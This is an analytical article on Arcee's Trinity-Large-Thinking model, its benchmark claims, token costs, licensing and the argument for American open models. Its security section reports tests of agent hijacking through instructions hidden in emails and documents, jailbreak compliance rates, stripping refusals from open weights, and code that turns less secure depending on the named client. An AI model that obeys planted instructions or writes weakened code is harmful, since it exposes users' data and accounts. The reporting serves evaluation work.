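The new post-training took two months. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on worked examples, including records of tool use, multi-step agent tasks and chains of reasoning. Arcee also used reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

Arcee did its post-training on 1,152 H100 chips, eighteen times as many as it had used for clients' models. Running them all continuously for two months would have used about 1.7 million chip-hours, slightly more than the pretraining run, though H100s are about half as fast as the chips used for pretraining. Atkins did not say how many hours Arcee used, but the real number was surely lower. Most of this work came after Arcee announced its $20 million total in January, so that sum cannot be the full cost of Trinity-Large-Thinking.

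The Decoder wrote that post-training of the new model was shorter than planned and that Arcee considered the result preliminary. Both remarks come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, which Arcee and its partners submitted on 19 February. The report evaluates Preview and the base model, so the remarks concern Preview rather than the new model.

The main change from Preview is that Thinking writes out its reasoning before each answer. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 24.0 to 96.3. The gains were smaller on GPQA Diamond (63.3 to 76.3) and MMLU-Pro (75.2 to 83.4). Reasoning usually helps more with competition problems, which a model can work through step by step, than with questions that require facts it never learned.

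### Reasoning in an agent's loop

Arcee AI's model card includes an example in which a customer asks an agent to cancel a subscription and gives an email address. The agent has one tool that looks up a customer by email and another that cancels a subscription but needs a customer number.

The model first generates reasoning that it needs the customer number, then outputs a request to look it up by email address. The surrounding program runs the lookup, since the model cannot, and adds the result, customer C2001 with an active Premium plan, to the conversation. The program then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which outputs a request to cancel C2001's subscription. The program cancels it and reports success. On the third call, the model outputs a message informing the customer that the subscription has ended. The loop stops because this output contains no tool request.

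With each call, the program has to send back the model's earlier reasoning as well as its answers and tool requests. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so without that reasoning, its input shows what it did but not why. Arcee warned that simple tasks may still work, but that in long ones the model can become incoherent and produce broken tool requests, for instance by placing one in the middle of its reasoning, where the program does not look for it. When a conversation gets too long, Arcee advises deleting the oldest exchanges entirely rather than removing the reasoning from recent ones.

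This makes Thinking a little harder to adopt than Preview, since a developer who switches from Preview without changing the program may get a worse agent. It also makes long tasks more expensive, because the customer pays for the same reasoning again with every call.

### What Arcee claimed, and its own table

In the launch post, Atkins made three claims that the press repeated. He wrote that "on many axes" the model was the strongest open model ever released outside China. He also wrote that it ranked second on PinchBench, a test of agents, just behind Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, and that its output tokens were roughly 96% cheaper than Opus 4.6's.

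Atkins did not list the axes. Arcee's results table could not have settled the first claim anyway, because the only non-Chinese rival in it, Opus, is not open. The table is much more useful for comparing Trinity with Chinese models.

| Test and what it measures | Trinity-Large-Thinking | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi-K2.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench: obeying precise and unusual instructions about an answer's form | 52.3 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 53.1 |
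| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 76.3 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Tau2-Airline: serving simulated airline customers within company rules | 88.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Tau2-Telecom: guiding simulated phone customers through repairs | 94.7 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.9 | 92.1 |
| PinchBench: office and coding tasks for a personal agent | 91.9 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 | 93.3 |
| AIME25: competition mathematics | 96.3 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
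| BFCLv4: choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs | 70.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 77.0 |
| MMLU-Pro: hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 83.4 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real faults in open-source software | 63.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 75.6 |

Trinity beat all three Chinese models on Tau2-Airline and PinchBench, and tied with Kimi for first place on AIME25. On Tau2-Telecom, BFCLv4 and MMLU-Pro, it beat one of them and lost to two. It came last on IFBench, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. In total, Trinity won 11 of the 27 one-on-one comparisons, tied one and lost 15.

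Five of those wins were against MiniMax-M2.7, whose weights were still unreleased on 1 April, although MiniMax had said it would publish them soon. Trinity won six of 18 comparisons against the two models that anyone could download that day. The table also omits Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the Chinese model closest to Trinity in total size.

Trinity's losses were larger than most of its wins. It trailed the weakest Chinese model by about 18 points on IFBench and by more than 7 on SWE-bench Verified. Its largest lead over the strongest Chinese model was 7.5 points, on Tau2-Airline. That benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the lead amounts to about four tasks.

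Trinity nearly matched Opus on IFBench, mainly because Opus did poorly; all three Chinese models scored above 70. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence for VentureBeat's conclusion, which cited it, that the new version had overcome Preview's trouble with instructions.

The SWE-bench row is probably the fairest in the table. Each problem is a real bug from one of 12 open-source projects, such as the web framework Django, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Results depend heavily on the program that lets the model read files and run commands, and companies often use whichever setup suits their own model. Arcee's table uses mini-swe-agent, a simple standard program, for all five models. According to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), the benchmark's maintainers also use it for their own comparisons. The 7.6-point gap to Kimi therefore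 likely reflects the models themselves.

The summary at the top of the model card makes Trinity look better than the table does. It calls Trinity's 94.7 on Tau2-Telecom "state-of-the-art", but GLM-5 and Kimi both scored higher. It also reports 98.2% on LiveCodeBench, a test of short programming problems, without giving any other model's score for comparison.

### How much second place on PinchBench meant

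PinchBench was only a few months old. Brendan O'Leary, who handles developer relations at the software company Kilo Code, started it as a side project, according to the company's *PinchBench v2*. He wanted to know which model to use with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that turns a language model into a personal agent with access to files, email and the web. Kilo sells a hosted version of OpenClaw called KiloClaw and offers its customers more than 500 models. The test became well known in March 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed it on stage and pointed to the result of Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Super.

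PinchBench's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* lists the 23 tasks the benchmark had when Arcee released its model. Most are ordinary office work, such as turning a request into a calendar file, writing a polite email to decline a meeting, sorting emails by urgency, or finding five real technology conferences with the correct dates and web addresses. Some involve a little programming, such as writing a script that fetches weather data. One only requires the agent to respond to a greeting.

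A program checks some tasks by looking for a file with the correct contents or for the use of a particular tool. Claude Opus grades others, such as writing a blog post, against a written scale. The remaining tasks combine the two methods. Language models may give higher grades to writing like their own, so using Opus as the judge could have helped Opus reach first place, but there is no obvious reason why it would have helped Trinity.

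Each of the 23 equally weighted tasks is worth about 4.3 points. Opus led Trinity by 1.4 points, or a third of one task, and Trinity led MiniMax-M2.7 by half a task. Differences that small can easily come from luck, since an agent does not do exactly the same thing each time.

The leaderboard showed both a model's best score and its average across runs, and these often differed widely. Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on PinchBench* lists both for six models as of 29 March, three days before Arcee's release. The table below compares the scores of four of these models with those Arcee published.

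| Model | Best run, late March | Average, late March | Arcee's table, 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5 | 81.6 | not included |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 82.3 | 93.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 89.8 |
| GLM-5 | 86.4 | 80.3 | 86.4 |

Arcee's figure for GLM-5 exactly matches that model's best run, so the company almost certainly compared best runs throughout. The four models' average scores are within two points of each other. Opus's best score also rose by nearly six points between the two lists, about four times its lead over Trinity. Either Opus had a lucky run or someone changed the test, so the order of the top models does not look very reliable.

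Scores are just as close in other snapshots from March. The three best runs on March 21 were by GPT-5.4 (90.5), Qwen3.5-27B (90.0) and Qwen3.5-397B (89.1), according to fmerian's Product Hunt discussion, *PinchBench*. Qwen3.5-27B, which has about a fifteenth of Trinity's parameters, is missing from Arcee's table. OpenClaw Report (2026) ranked models by average score instead and put Nemotron 3 Super first with 84.7, followed by five models between 80.1 and 80.8.

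Ranking models by their best run did not necessarily favour Trinity, because it was new and models that have been tested many times have had more chances at a high score. Trinity's average score is missing. Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw*, a later ranking, advises customers to trust the average over "a lucky peak". It lists 20 models, the last of which averaged 78.2%, and Trinity is not among them. Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are not listed either, so Trinity's absence may only mean that newer models or different runs had displaced the spring's results.

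O'Leary acknowledged the first version's faults when he replaced it. According to Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here*, the ranking ignored how many tasks a model had attempted, so a model with a perfect score on one easy task ranked above one that scored 94.8% on all 23. Grading sometimes started before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without any warning. At least one task was nearly impossible, with a 95% failure rate for most models. This was probably image generation, since OpenClaw Report found that almost every model scored near zero on it. The new version has 148 tasks, adjusts scores for the number attempted and shows how much a model's results vary.

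Kilo also had a business connection with Arcee. It had offered Preview to its users for free since January, and when it announced the offer, it praised Arcee's devotion to open models as "a philosophy that we share". O'Leary said Kilo had partnerships with companies that serve models, which sometimes let it test a model before release. Kilo benefits from good relations with every company on its leaderboard, including Arcee's rivals, and nothing suggests that it favoured Trinity.

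The openness of the test is a bigger worry. PinchBench publishes its tasks and grading code, so anyone can check a result, but any developer can also train a model on them. Arcee was post-training a model for OpenClaw users during the same two months. There is no evidence that it trained on the tasks, but training on similar office work would also raise the score, as well as make the model more useful to those users.

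### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis ran several of the same benchmarks in the spring and got results close to Arcee's own. Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026) republishes Artificial Analysis's results.

| Test | Arcee | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.3 | 75.2 |
| IFBench | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| Tau2 (Telecom) | 94.7 | 90.1 |

One score is slightly higher than Arcee's and two are lower, as expected from ordinary variation. Arcee seems to have reported its numbers honestly.

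Artificial Analysis also ran tests that Arcee's table leaves out, and Trinity did much worse on those. It scored 22.7% on the hard version of Terminal-Bench, in which an agent completes technical jobs by typing commands, and 36.1% on SciCode, which covers scientific programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 14.7%. It got 33% on a test of reasoning over long documents, although it found nearly every planted item in Arcee's own long-text test. The Terminal-Bench result matters most for Arcee's case because that test also measures agent work. Trinity was good at customer service and office chores but much weaker at agent tasks that need technical skill.

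The index that Artificial Analysis used that spring averaged ten benchmarks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 when that version appeared in January. Trinity scored 31.9, compared with 50 for GLM-5 in February. In a ranking published by the consultancy MEO Advisors, Trinity was slightly below OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and just below Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that runs on a good laptop. It was almost ten points below Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has fewer active parameters than Trinity.

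Trinity's subscore for agent work, the strength Arcee was aiming for, was 56.4, more than twice its 27.2 for coding, and a single average hides that difference. Even so, an 18-point gap to GLM-5 is very large. Arcee's nine benchmarks suggest that Trinity sometimes beats the Chinese flagships and sometimes loses to them, but the index, whose components Arcee did not choose, places it in a lower class.

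Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, reached a similar result. Its *Trinity Large Thinking* (2026) reports a score of 17.98% on the company's combined index, with a margin of error of about four points, ranking the model 61st out of 67. Vals ran the model through Arcee's own service, but at a temperature of 0.3 rather than the 0.45 to 0.6 Arcee recommends. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The wrong setting can somewhat reduce a reasoning model's accuracy, but it is unlikely to account for such a low rank.

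In kristianp's Hacker News thread *Trinity Large Thinking*, a developer reported trying the model on 25 database tasks that require an agent to write queries. It solved 16, while Preview solved 17 and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters solved 23. With so few tasks, the one-task difference from Preview means nothing, and it does not refute Atkins's statement that Thinking was far better than Preview at using tools over many steps. The gap to Qwen is harder to dismiss. The developer guessed that models good at this kind of work had trained on many more tokens or had much heavier post-training, and two months is short by the standards of the large Chinese companies.

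Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI* shows that Trinity's score had dropped to 11 by autumn. It dropped only because Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the older tests with harder ones, many based on long business tasks.

### Price per token and cost per task

Arcee charged $0.90 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 4.6. Arcee's price was 96.4% lower, so Atkins's "roughly 96%" is correct. Opus cost nearly 28 times as much as Arcee's model, and NVIDIA, whose chips Arcee used, put the figure for leading closed reasoning models in general at about 20 times.

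But nobody buys tokens for their own sake. A customer wants a finished task, and its cost depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes and how often it succeeds:

cost per success = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate

Input matters a great deal for agents because every call resends the conversation so far to the model. Suppose an agent needs ten calls, starting with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each call adds 1,000 tokens of the model's writing and 1,000 tokens of tool results. The model writes only 10,000 tokens in total but reads 140,000. The table shows what this task would cost at the developers' approximate list prices in April 2026, ignoring the discounts that many services give for repeated input.

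| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | $0.25 | $0.90 | 4.4 cents |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 5.4 cents |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $0.60 | $3.00 | 11.4 cents |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $3.20 | 17.2 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 95 cents |

Trinity was the cheapest of the five, but only slightly cheaper than MiniMax. Customers could also download GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 and run them on their own machines, or buy access from other services that competed on price. The 96% figure compares Trinity with an expensive closed model, and a developer already using Chinese models would save much less by switching.

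The example also assumes that every model writes the same amount, but Trinity generated 150 million output tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, about three and a half times the median of 43 million, according to devtake's *Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking is a 399B open MoE that costs 96% less*. If it generated 3,500 tokens per call in the example instead of 1,000, it would generate 35,000 in total and process about 250,000 input tokens, because the extra reasoning has to stay in the conversation. The cost would more than double, to 9.5 cents.

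That is still only a tenth of the cost of Opus. The gap narrows a little more after allowing for failures. At the success rates from SWE-bench Verified, each solved task would cost about 15 cents with Trinity and $1.26 with Opus, a saving of 88%. The claim of a large saving over Opus therefore holds, at least where a failed attempt costs only tokens. If a person has to find and repair the agent's mistakes, the cost of their time will quickly exceed the difference of about a dollar.

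The advantage over the Chinese models is less certain. At 9.5 cents, Trinity would cost more than MiniMax in the example and only a little less than Kimi. But the Chinese models also write out their reasoning and probably use more tokens than the median, so the example probably makes Trinity look more expensive relative to them than it is. Determining which model was cheapest would require token counts for the same tasks.

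MEO Advisors (2026) measured cost per correct answer in a private test of logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles, which have little in common with the office work Arcee had in mind. Trinity came last of 22 models, with 26 correct answers out of 151. It used an average of 6,287 tokens per question, but a customer would pay for nearly six attempts for each correct answer, or 36,511 tokens at a cost of 3.5 cents.

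## The argument for an American open model, and the objections

A developer choosing an open model on scores and price alone in April 2026 would often have picked a Chinese one. Arcee also needed people to care where a model came from, and it had started arguing that this mattered before it finished Trinity Large.

In its December 2025 manifesto, Arcee AI complained that American work on open models mostly meant "polishing other people's checkpoints", and promised a family of models "trained end to end in America". It offered customers weights they could own and an origin their lawyers could accept. Atkins made a broader claim in the April launch post, writing that the United States needed permissive open weights of its own before it could fully claim to be leading in AI. The company's website later described its products as "Open models from an American research lab".

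Of the two, Atkins sounded less sure about promoting Trinity as American. He told Interconnects in January that he had never wanted the model's nationality to be its main selling point, because "ultimately people are gonna use the best".

US government agencies and members of Congress have argued that Chinese models have security flaws and political bias, and these arguments have become a large part of the case for models like Trinity. Neither the manifesto nor the launch post mentions these concerns.

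### What a user can own

Atkins wrote in April that developers need models they can "inspect, post-train, host, distill, and own". That is a good reason to choose an open model over a closed one, but not to choose Trinity over GLM-5, because Z.ai's MIT licence allows the same things.

Arcee published the weights of four versions of Trinity Large: Thinking, Preview, Base and TrueBase. It also published quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely so the model needs less memory. It did not publish the 17 trillion tokens of pretraining text or the post-training data, which Atkins said in January came to 230 billion tokens.

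Without the training data, customers are limited in what they can do with the model. Atkins told Interconnects that Arcee could customise Trinity well partly because it knew what data went into the late stages of training, which a customer who downloads the weights does not. Lambert said that anyone who wants to continue the pretraining, for instance on a large archive of biology papers, needs to mix in some of the original text, or the model becomes unstable. So a customer can fine-tune Trinity without Arcee's help but would probably need it for deeper changes. Users of Chinese models have the same problem. NVIDIA, for example, lists the training data of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as undisclosed.

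Arcee had commercial reasons for a permissive licence as well as principled ones. It once tried to charge larger companies for MergeKit, its model-merging program, but gave up because a customer could get a researcher to rebuild it in a week. Atkins called open source "an unbelievable marketing tactic" and said nobody would care about Arcee without it.

Trinity-Large-Thinking was released under Apache 2.0, but on 29 May 2026 Arcee moved the whole Trinity family to a new licence, OpenMDW-1.1. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, had released the licence the day before, and Nvidia adopted it for future models at the same time. Atkins (2026) explained in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that Apache 2.0 suits code but was never meant to cover everything in a model release, which includes weights, configuration files, test materials and sometimes data.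 Developers had to work out how Apache 2.0 applied to each part, whereas OpenMDW covers every part in one short text.

The new licence leaves most users' rights as they were. The biggest difference is in what a user loses by suing. Under Apache 2.0, a user who sues, claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent, loses the patent rights that came with the licence. Under OpenMDW-1.1, a user who brings a patent or copyright suit against the model loses every right to it, unless the other side sued first. One defender of the licence said in the *For Approval* discussion that it covers copyright because developers build models out of huge numbers of existing works, so the lawsuit they realistically face is about copyright. A newspaper would therefore lose its right to use Trinity as soon as it sued Arcee for training on its articles.

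The table draws on a comparison by Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, the Linux Foundation's request that the Open Source Initiative approve the licence.

| Licence | Examples | Duties when passing on a copy | Lawsuits that cost the user rights | Model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 | Keep the licence and copyright notice | None | Not mentioned |
| Apache 2.0 | Trinity until May 2026, Qwen3.8-27B | Keep the licence and notices, and state any changes | Patent suits (patent rights only) | Not mentioned |
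| OpenMDW-1.1 | Trinity since May 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Keep the licence and notices | Patent or copyright suits (all rights) | No restrictions |

In April the main Chinese licences were about as generous as Arcee's, but that changed somewhat over the year. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July under its own licence (SemiAnalysis). In November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported that new Chinese licences required some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees also said Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

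A company that has already downloaded a model under MIT or Apache 2.0 can keep using it, but the next version may come on worse terms, or not at all, just after the company has built a product around the current one. Arcee could change its terms too, as it had with MergeKit. Still, an American supplier with a consistently permissive licence was more valuable to a large company in November than in April.

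### Compliance, and the companies that use Chinese models anyway

In the manifesto, Arcee called the legal argument "Jurisdictional Safety". It answered the compliance officers by arguing that training data handled entirely in the United States offered "legal certainty that foreign black-box models cannot".

That claim is too strong, because Arcee has not released the training data and customers cannot check it. The OpenMDW licence also makes users "solely responsible" for clearing any rights that other people hold in the model, and Apache 2.0 gives no guarantee against infringement either. A bank that wants certainty would need a separate contract in which Arcee takes on that risk. Arcee is still an American company that knows what it trained on and can answer a lawyer's questions, which is useful but depends on trusting Arcee.

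The usual objection is that a company can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending any data to China. This is correct, but it may not matter to a customer whose purchasing rules exclude software by country of origin, wherever it runs. Atkins expected Trinity to appeal to companies whose compliance or legal teams "won't let them use something out of China".

Many American companies have no such rule. The House Select Committee on China announced in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that the two House committees had opened an investigation in April 2026 into Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They later added the food delivery company DoorDash. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches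 investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) summarised the investigation's figures. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The three companies used the models for customer support, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

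Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) noted that the committees called the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and, in the parts Bot Mutiny had reviewed, did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. Such use of Chinese models is hard to measure because free downloads do not appear in sales figures.

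McQuade's clients and Airbnb are probably both telling the truth about what they want. Arcee's early clients worked in fields such as law and healthcare, which regulators and auditors scrutinize more closely than holiday rentals. Some companies therefore do refuse to use Chinese models, but far from all do, and nobody has shown how many refuse.

A company without such a rule might still worry about facing one later. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. The committees' chairmen compared the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies whose equipment small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen argued that models would be even harder to remove, because people adapt and rename them until nobody can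 tell where they came from.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that knows which model it uses can replace it without physical work on towers, and the six-month estimate was for a difficult case. But a buyer who thinks a ban is likely could sensibly accept a slightly worse American model as insurance.

### Security

The House committees accepted that running Chinese models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But it does not change how the models behave, which is what the US government's tests have concentrated on.

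The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's online service, so the results apply to companies that host the models themselves.

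The most worrying results concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an agent reading it will follow them instead of its user's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

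CAISI is not neutral. Its duties include securing American leadership in AI, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But differences this large are unlikely to come from a slanted choice of questions.

They may say more about DeepSeek than about China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found a much more resistant model. The testers put agents in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

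GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when they were combined with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when the requests did not sound malicious, it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

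The American models had an advantage in these tests. CAISI tested them through public online services, where the developers can add separate filters that block dangerous requests, but it ran GLM-5.2 directly from its weights. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference between closed and open models. Someone who downloads Trinity does not get a company's filters either.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals by training it further or editing the weights directly. The House committees said this costs a few thousand dollars in computing for Z.ai's newest model, which they described as dangerously good at hacking. Refusals would be just as easy to remove from an American open model with the same abilities. An American alternative could give companies a supplier they trust more, but it would not keep powerful open models away from criminals.

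The security case for Trinity also lacks evidence about Trinity itself. The benchmarks in Arcee AI's model card measure ability, not safety. Neither the card nor the launch post gives results for hijacking, jailbreaks, dangerous biology or hacking requests, or political bias. CAISI's table of results for GLM-5.2 includes DeepSeek V4 Pro and three closed American models, but not Trinity.

Like Arcee, Z.ai published no security or safeguard results for its model, GLM-5.2. But buyers could read a government report on how often attackers hijack GLM-5.2, and had nothing comparable for Trinity. This gap matters because Arcee recommends Trinity for OpenClaw, whose agents may read their users' email and act on what they find.

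A harder problem is behaviour that ordinary tests might miss. The House committees listed this among their main findings, and a small experiment from October 2026 shows what it could look like. Hirundo, a company that tests and repairs open-weight models, repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B to write the same web service, which had user accounts and stored private text. Hirundo changed only the sentence in the instructions that named the client, then attacked the finished programs with standard tools.

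The attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Even with security instructions added, 74% of the American contractor's programs were exploitable, compared with 59% of the neutral client's.

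A buyer who tested the model without naming a client would never see this pattern, and running the model on private servers would not help, because the flaw is in the code it writes. But the experiment does not show sabotage, and Hirundo, which sells repairs for such problems, said it could not tell whether anyone had created the gap on purpose. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) pointed out that Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen from 11 because it had the clearest gap. The average gap over ordinary programming work is probably smaller. Nobody had replicated the result by 1 November.

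The experiment also included no American model. Training text about defence contractors or Hong Kong activists could affect any model's code in odd ways, so without a comparison nobody can say that a model's Chinese origin was the cause. Running the same test on Trinity would be cheap, and buyers would learn more from the result than from knowing where Trinity was made.

### Political bias

China's rules for AI services forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and do not specifically mention publishing weights. But companies often use the same models at home and abroad, so the rules can also affect the weights they publish.

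NIST reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company whose customers write in English would therefore see much less of the bias than one serving Chinese speakers.

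The largest comparison, Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026), found a similar pattern with many exceptions. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in five language versions. Most models were more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese, and the Chinese models changed the most. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally reduced the bias, as did running it as a coding agent. Some Chinese models criticised the government openly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

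Most of the recent Chinese models in Ozerov's test rarely refused to answer. They more often gave the official position as their answer, which a user could easily miss, unlike a refusal. Some models also used official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China in routine tasks that were not about politics. One of these was OpenAI's newest image model, so models from American developers can have this problem too.

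The bias hardly matters for many uses. Airbnb's assistant, for example, presumably gets few questions about Tiananmen Square. It matters more for a school, a newspaper or a government office, though those customers can try to train the bias away.

Nous Research, an American developer of open models, tried this in November 2026 with Arete-27B, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. According to *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026), Nous collected about 35,000 prompts on seven topics and had Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, answer them. It then trained Qwen on about 29,000 of the answers.

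To measure the result, Nous wrote 803 other prompts on subjects such as freedom of expression, state ideology and data privacy, and removed any overlapping prompts from the training set. Each new prompt came with two to four facts from a cited source that a good answer should include. Another model, Grok 4.7, graded the answers. It marked as propaganda any answer that presented the state's account as its own, and had to quote the offending phrase. It separately scored each answer from 0 to 5 on how many of the required facts it included, with an automatic zero for contradicting any of them.

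| Result on the 803 prompts | Qwen3.8-27B | Arete-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing propaganda | 22% | 0.9% |
| Propaganda on freedom of expression | 60% | 1% |
| Average fact score, out of 5 | 2.32 | 2.98 |
| Answers with a fact score of zero | 359 | 216 |

The number of answers containing propaganda fell from roughly 177 to about seven, and the model lost no measurable ability. Its score on Nous's own agent benchmark went from 65.77% to 65.60%, and its Terminal-Bench score rose from 67% to 70%. The training used about 53 million tokens, while Arcee's pretraining used more than 100,000 times as many. If political bias were the only objection to Chinese models, retraining a Chinese model would be far cheaper than building an American one.

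Arete's answers improved much less in factual content than in tone. More than a quarter still scored zero, so the model had mostly stopped repeating the official account but had not always learned what that account leaves out. Nous also designed the training and the test, which covered similar topics, so a bias on a subject Nous did not think of could survive. Ozerov had found in October that earlier fine-tuned Qwen models were less favourable to China but that the original bias could "still creep out".

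A company called Interpretic got a comparable result by editing Qwen3.8-27B's weights directly. When asked 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, the original model censored 98 and the edited one censored four. Like Nous, Interpretic was testing its own product. It cautioned that a substantive answer was not necessarily correct.

Nous's method complicates the argument that fine-tuning is a reason not to build American models. Nous needed another model to supply better answers, and it wanted an open one because closed developers restrict training on their models' answers. It chose an American model, after also considering Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and rejecting it for its uneven record on Chinese topics. So American open models are useful even for repairing Chinese ones, but somebody has to test them on Chinese topics first, and nobody appears to have published such a test of Trinity.

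### National standing

The idea that the United States cannot fully lead in AI without its own open models is hard to test because it depends on what leading means. American companies were ahead in the quality of their best models, which were closed. Atkins meant something closer to supplying the models other people build on, and China was clearly ahead in that.

The House committees agreed with Atkins about the problem. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they recognised that American companies might choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower cost and room for customisation. Their November report, published more than seven months after Trinity-Large-Thinking became available, concluded that the United States still had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance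 customers wanted.

American companies also gain a great deal from Chinese models. When Anysphere fine-tunes one for Cursor, it sells a product built on expensive pretraining that Moonshot or Alibaba paid for. This looks like a bargain as long as good Chinese models stay free. The national argument therefore depends on what happens if the supply stops or the terms get worse, as the closed releases of March and April 2026 briefly suggested they might. An American developer that started only then would need months to catch up. Arcee took six months to get from its first small model to Trinity Large, even with inexpensive, well-tested methods to copy.

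Many of those ideas were Chinese, as the manifesto acknowledges. It describes Trinity's design as global advances inside a "US-controlled data pipeline". Arcee's instructions for running Trinity-Large-Thinking tell users to select the settings named after DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Coder, because the model marks its reasoning and tool requests in the same formats as those models. Using these ideas and formats gives no Chinese company control over Trinity. Arcee is independent in its training and weights, but its research still relies on Chinese developers continuing to publish.

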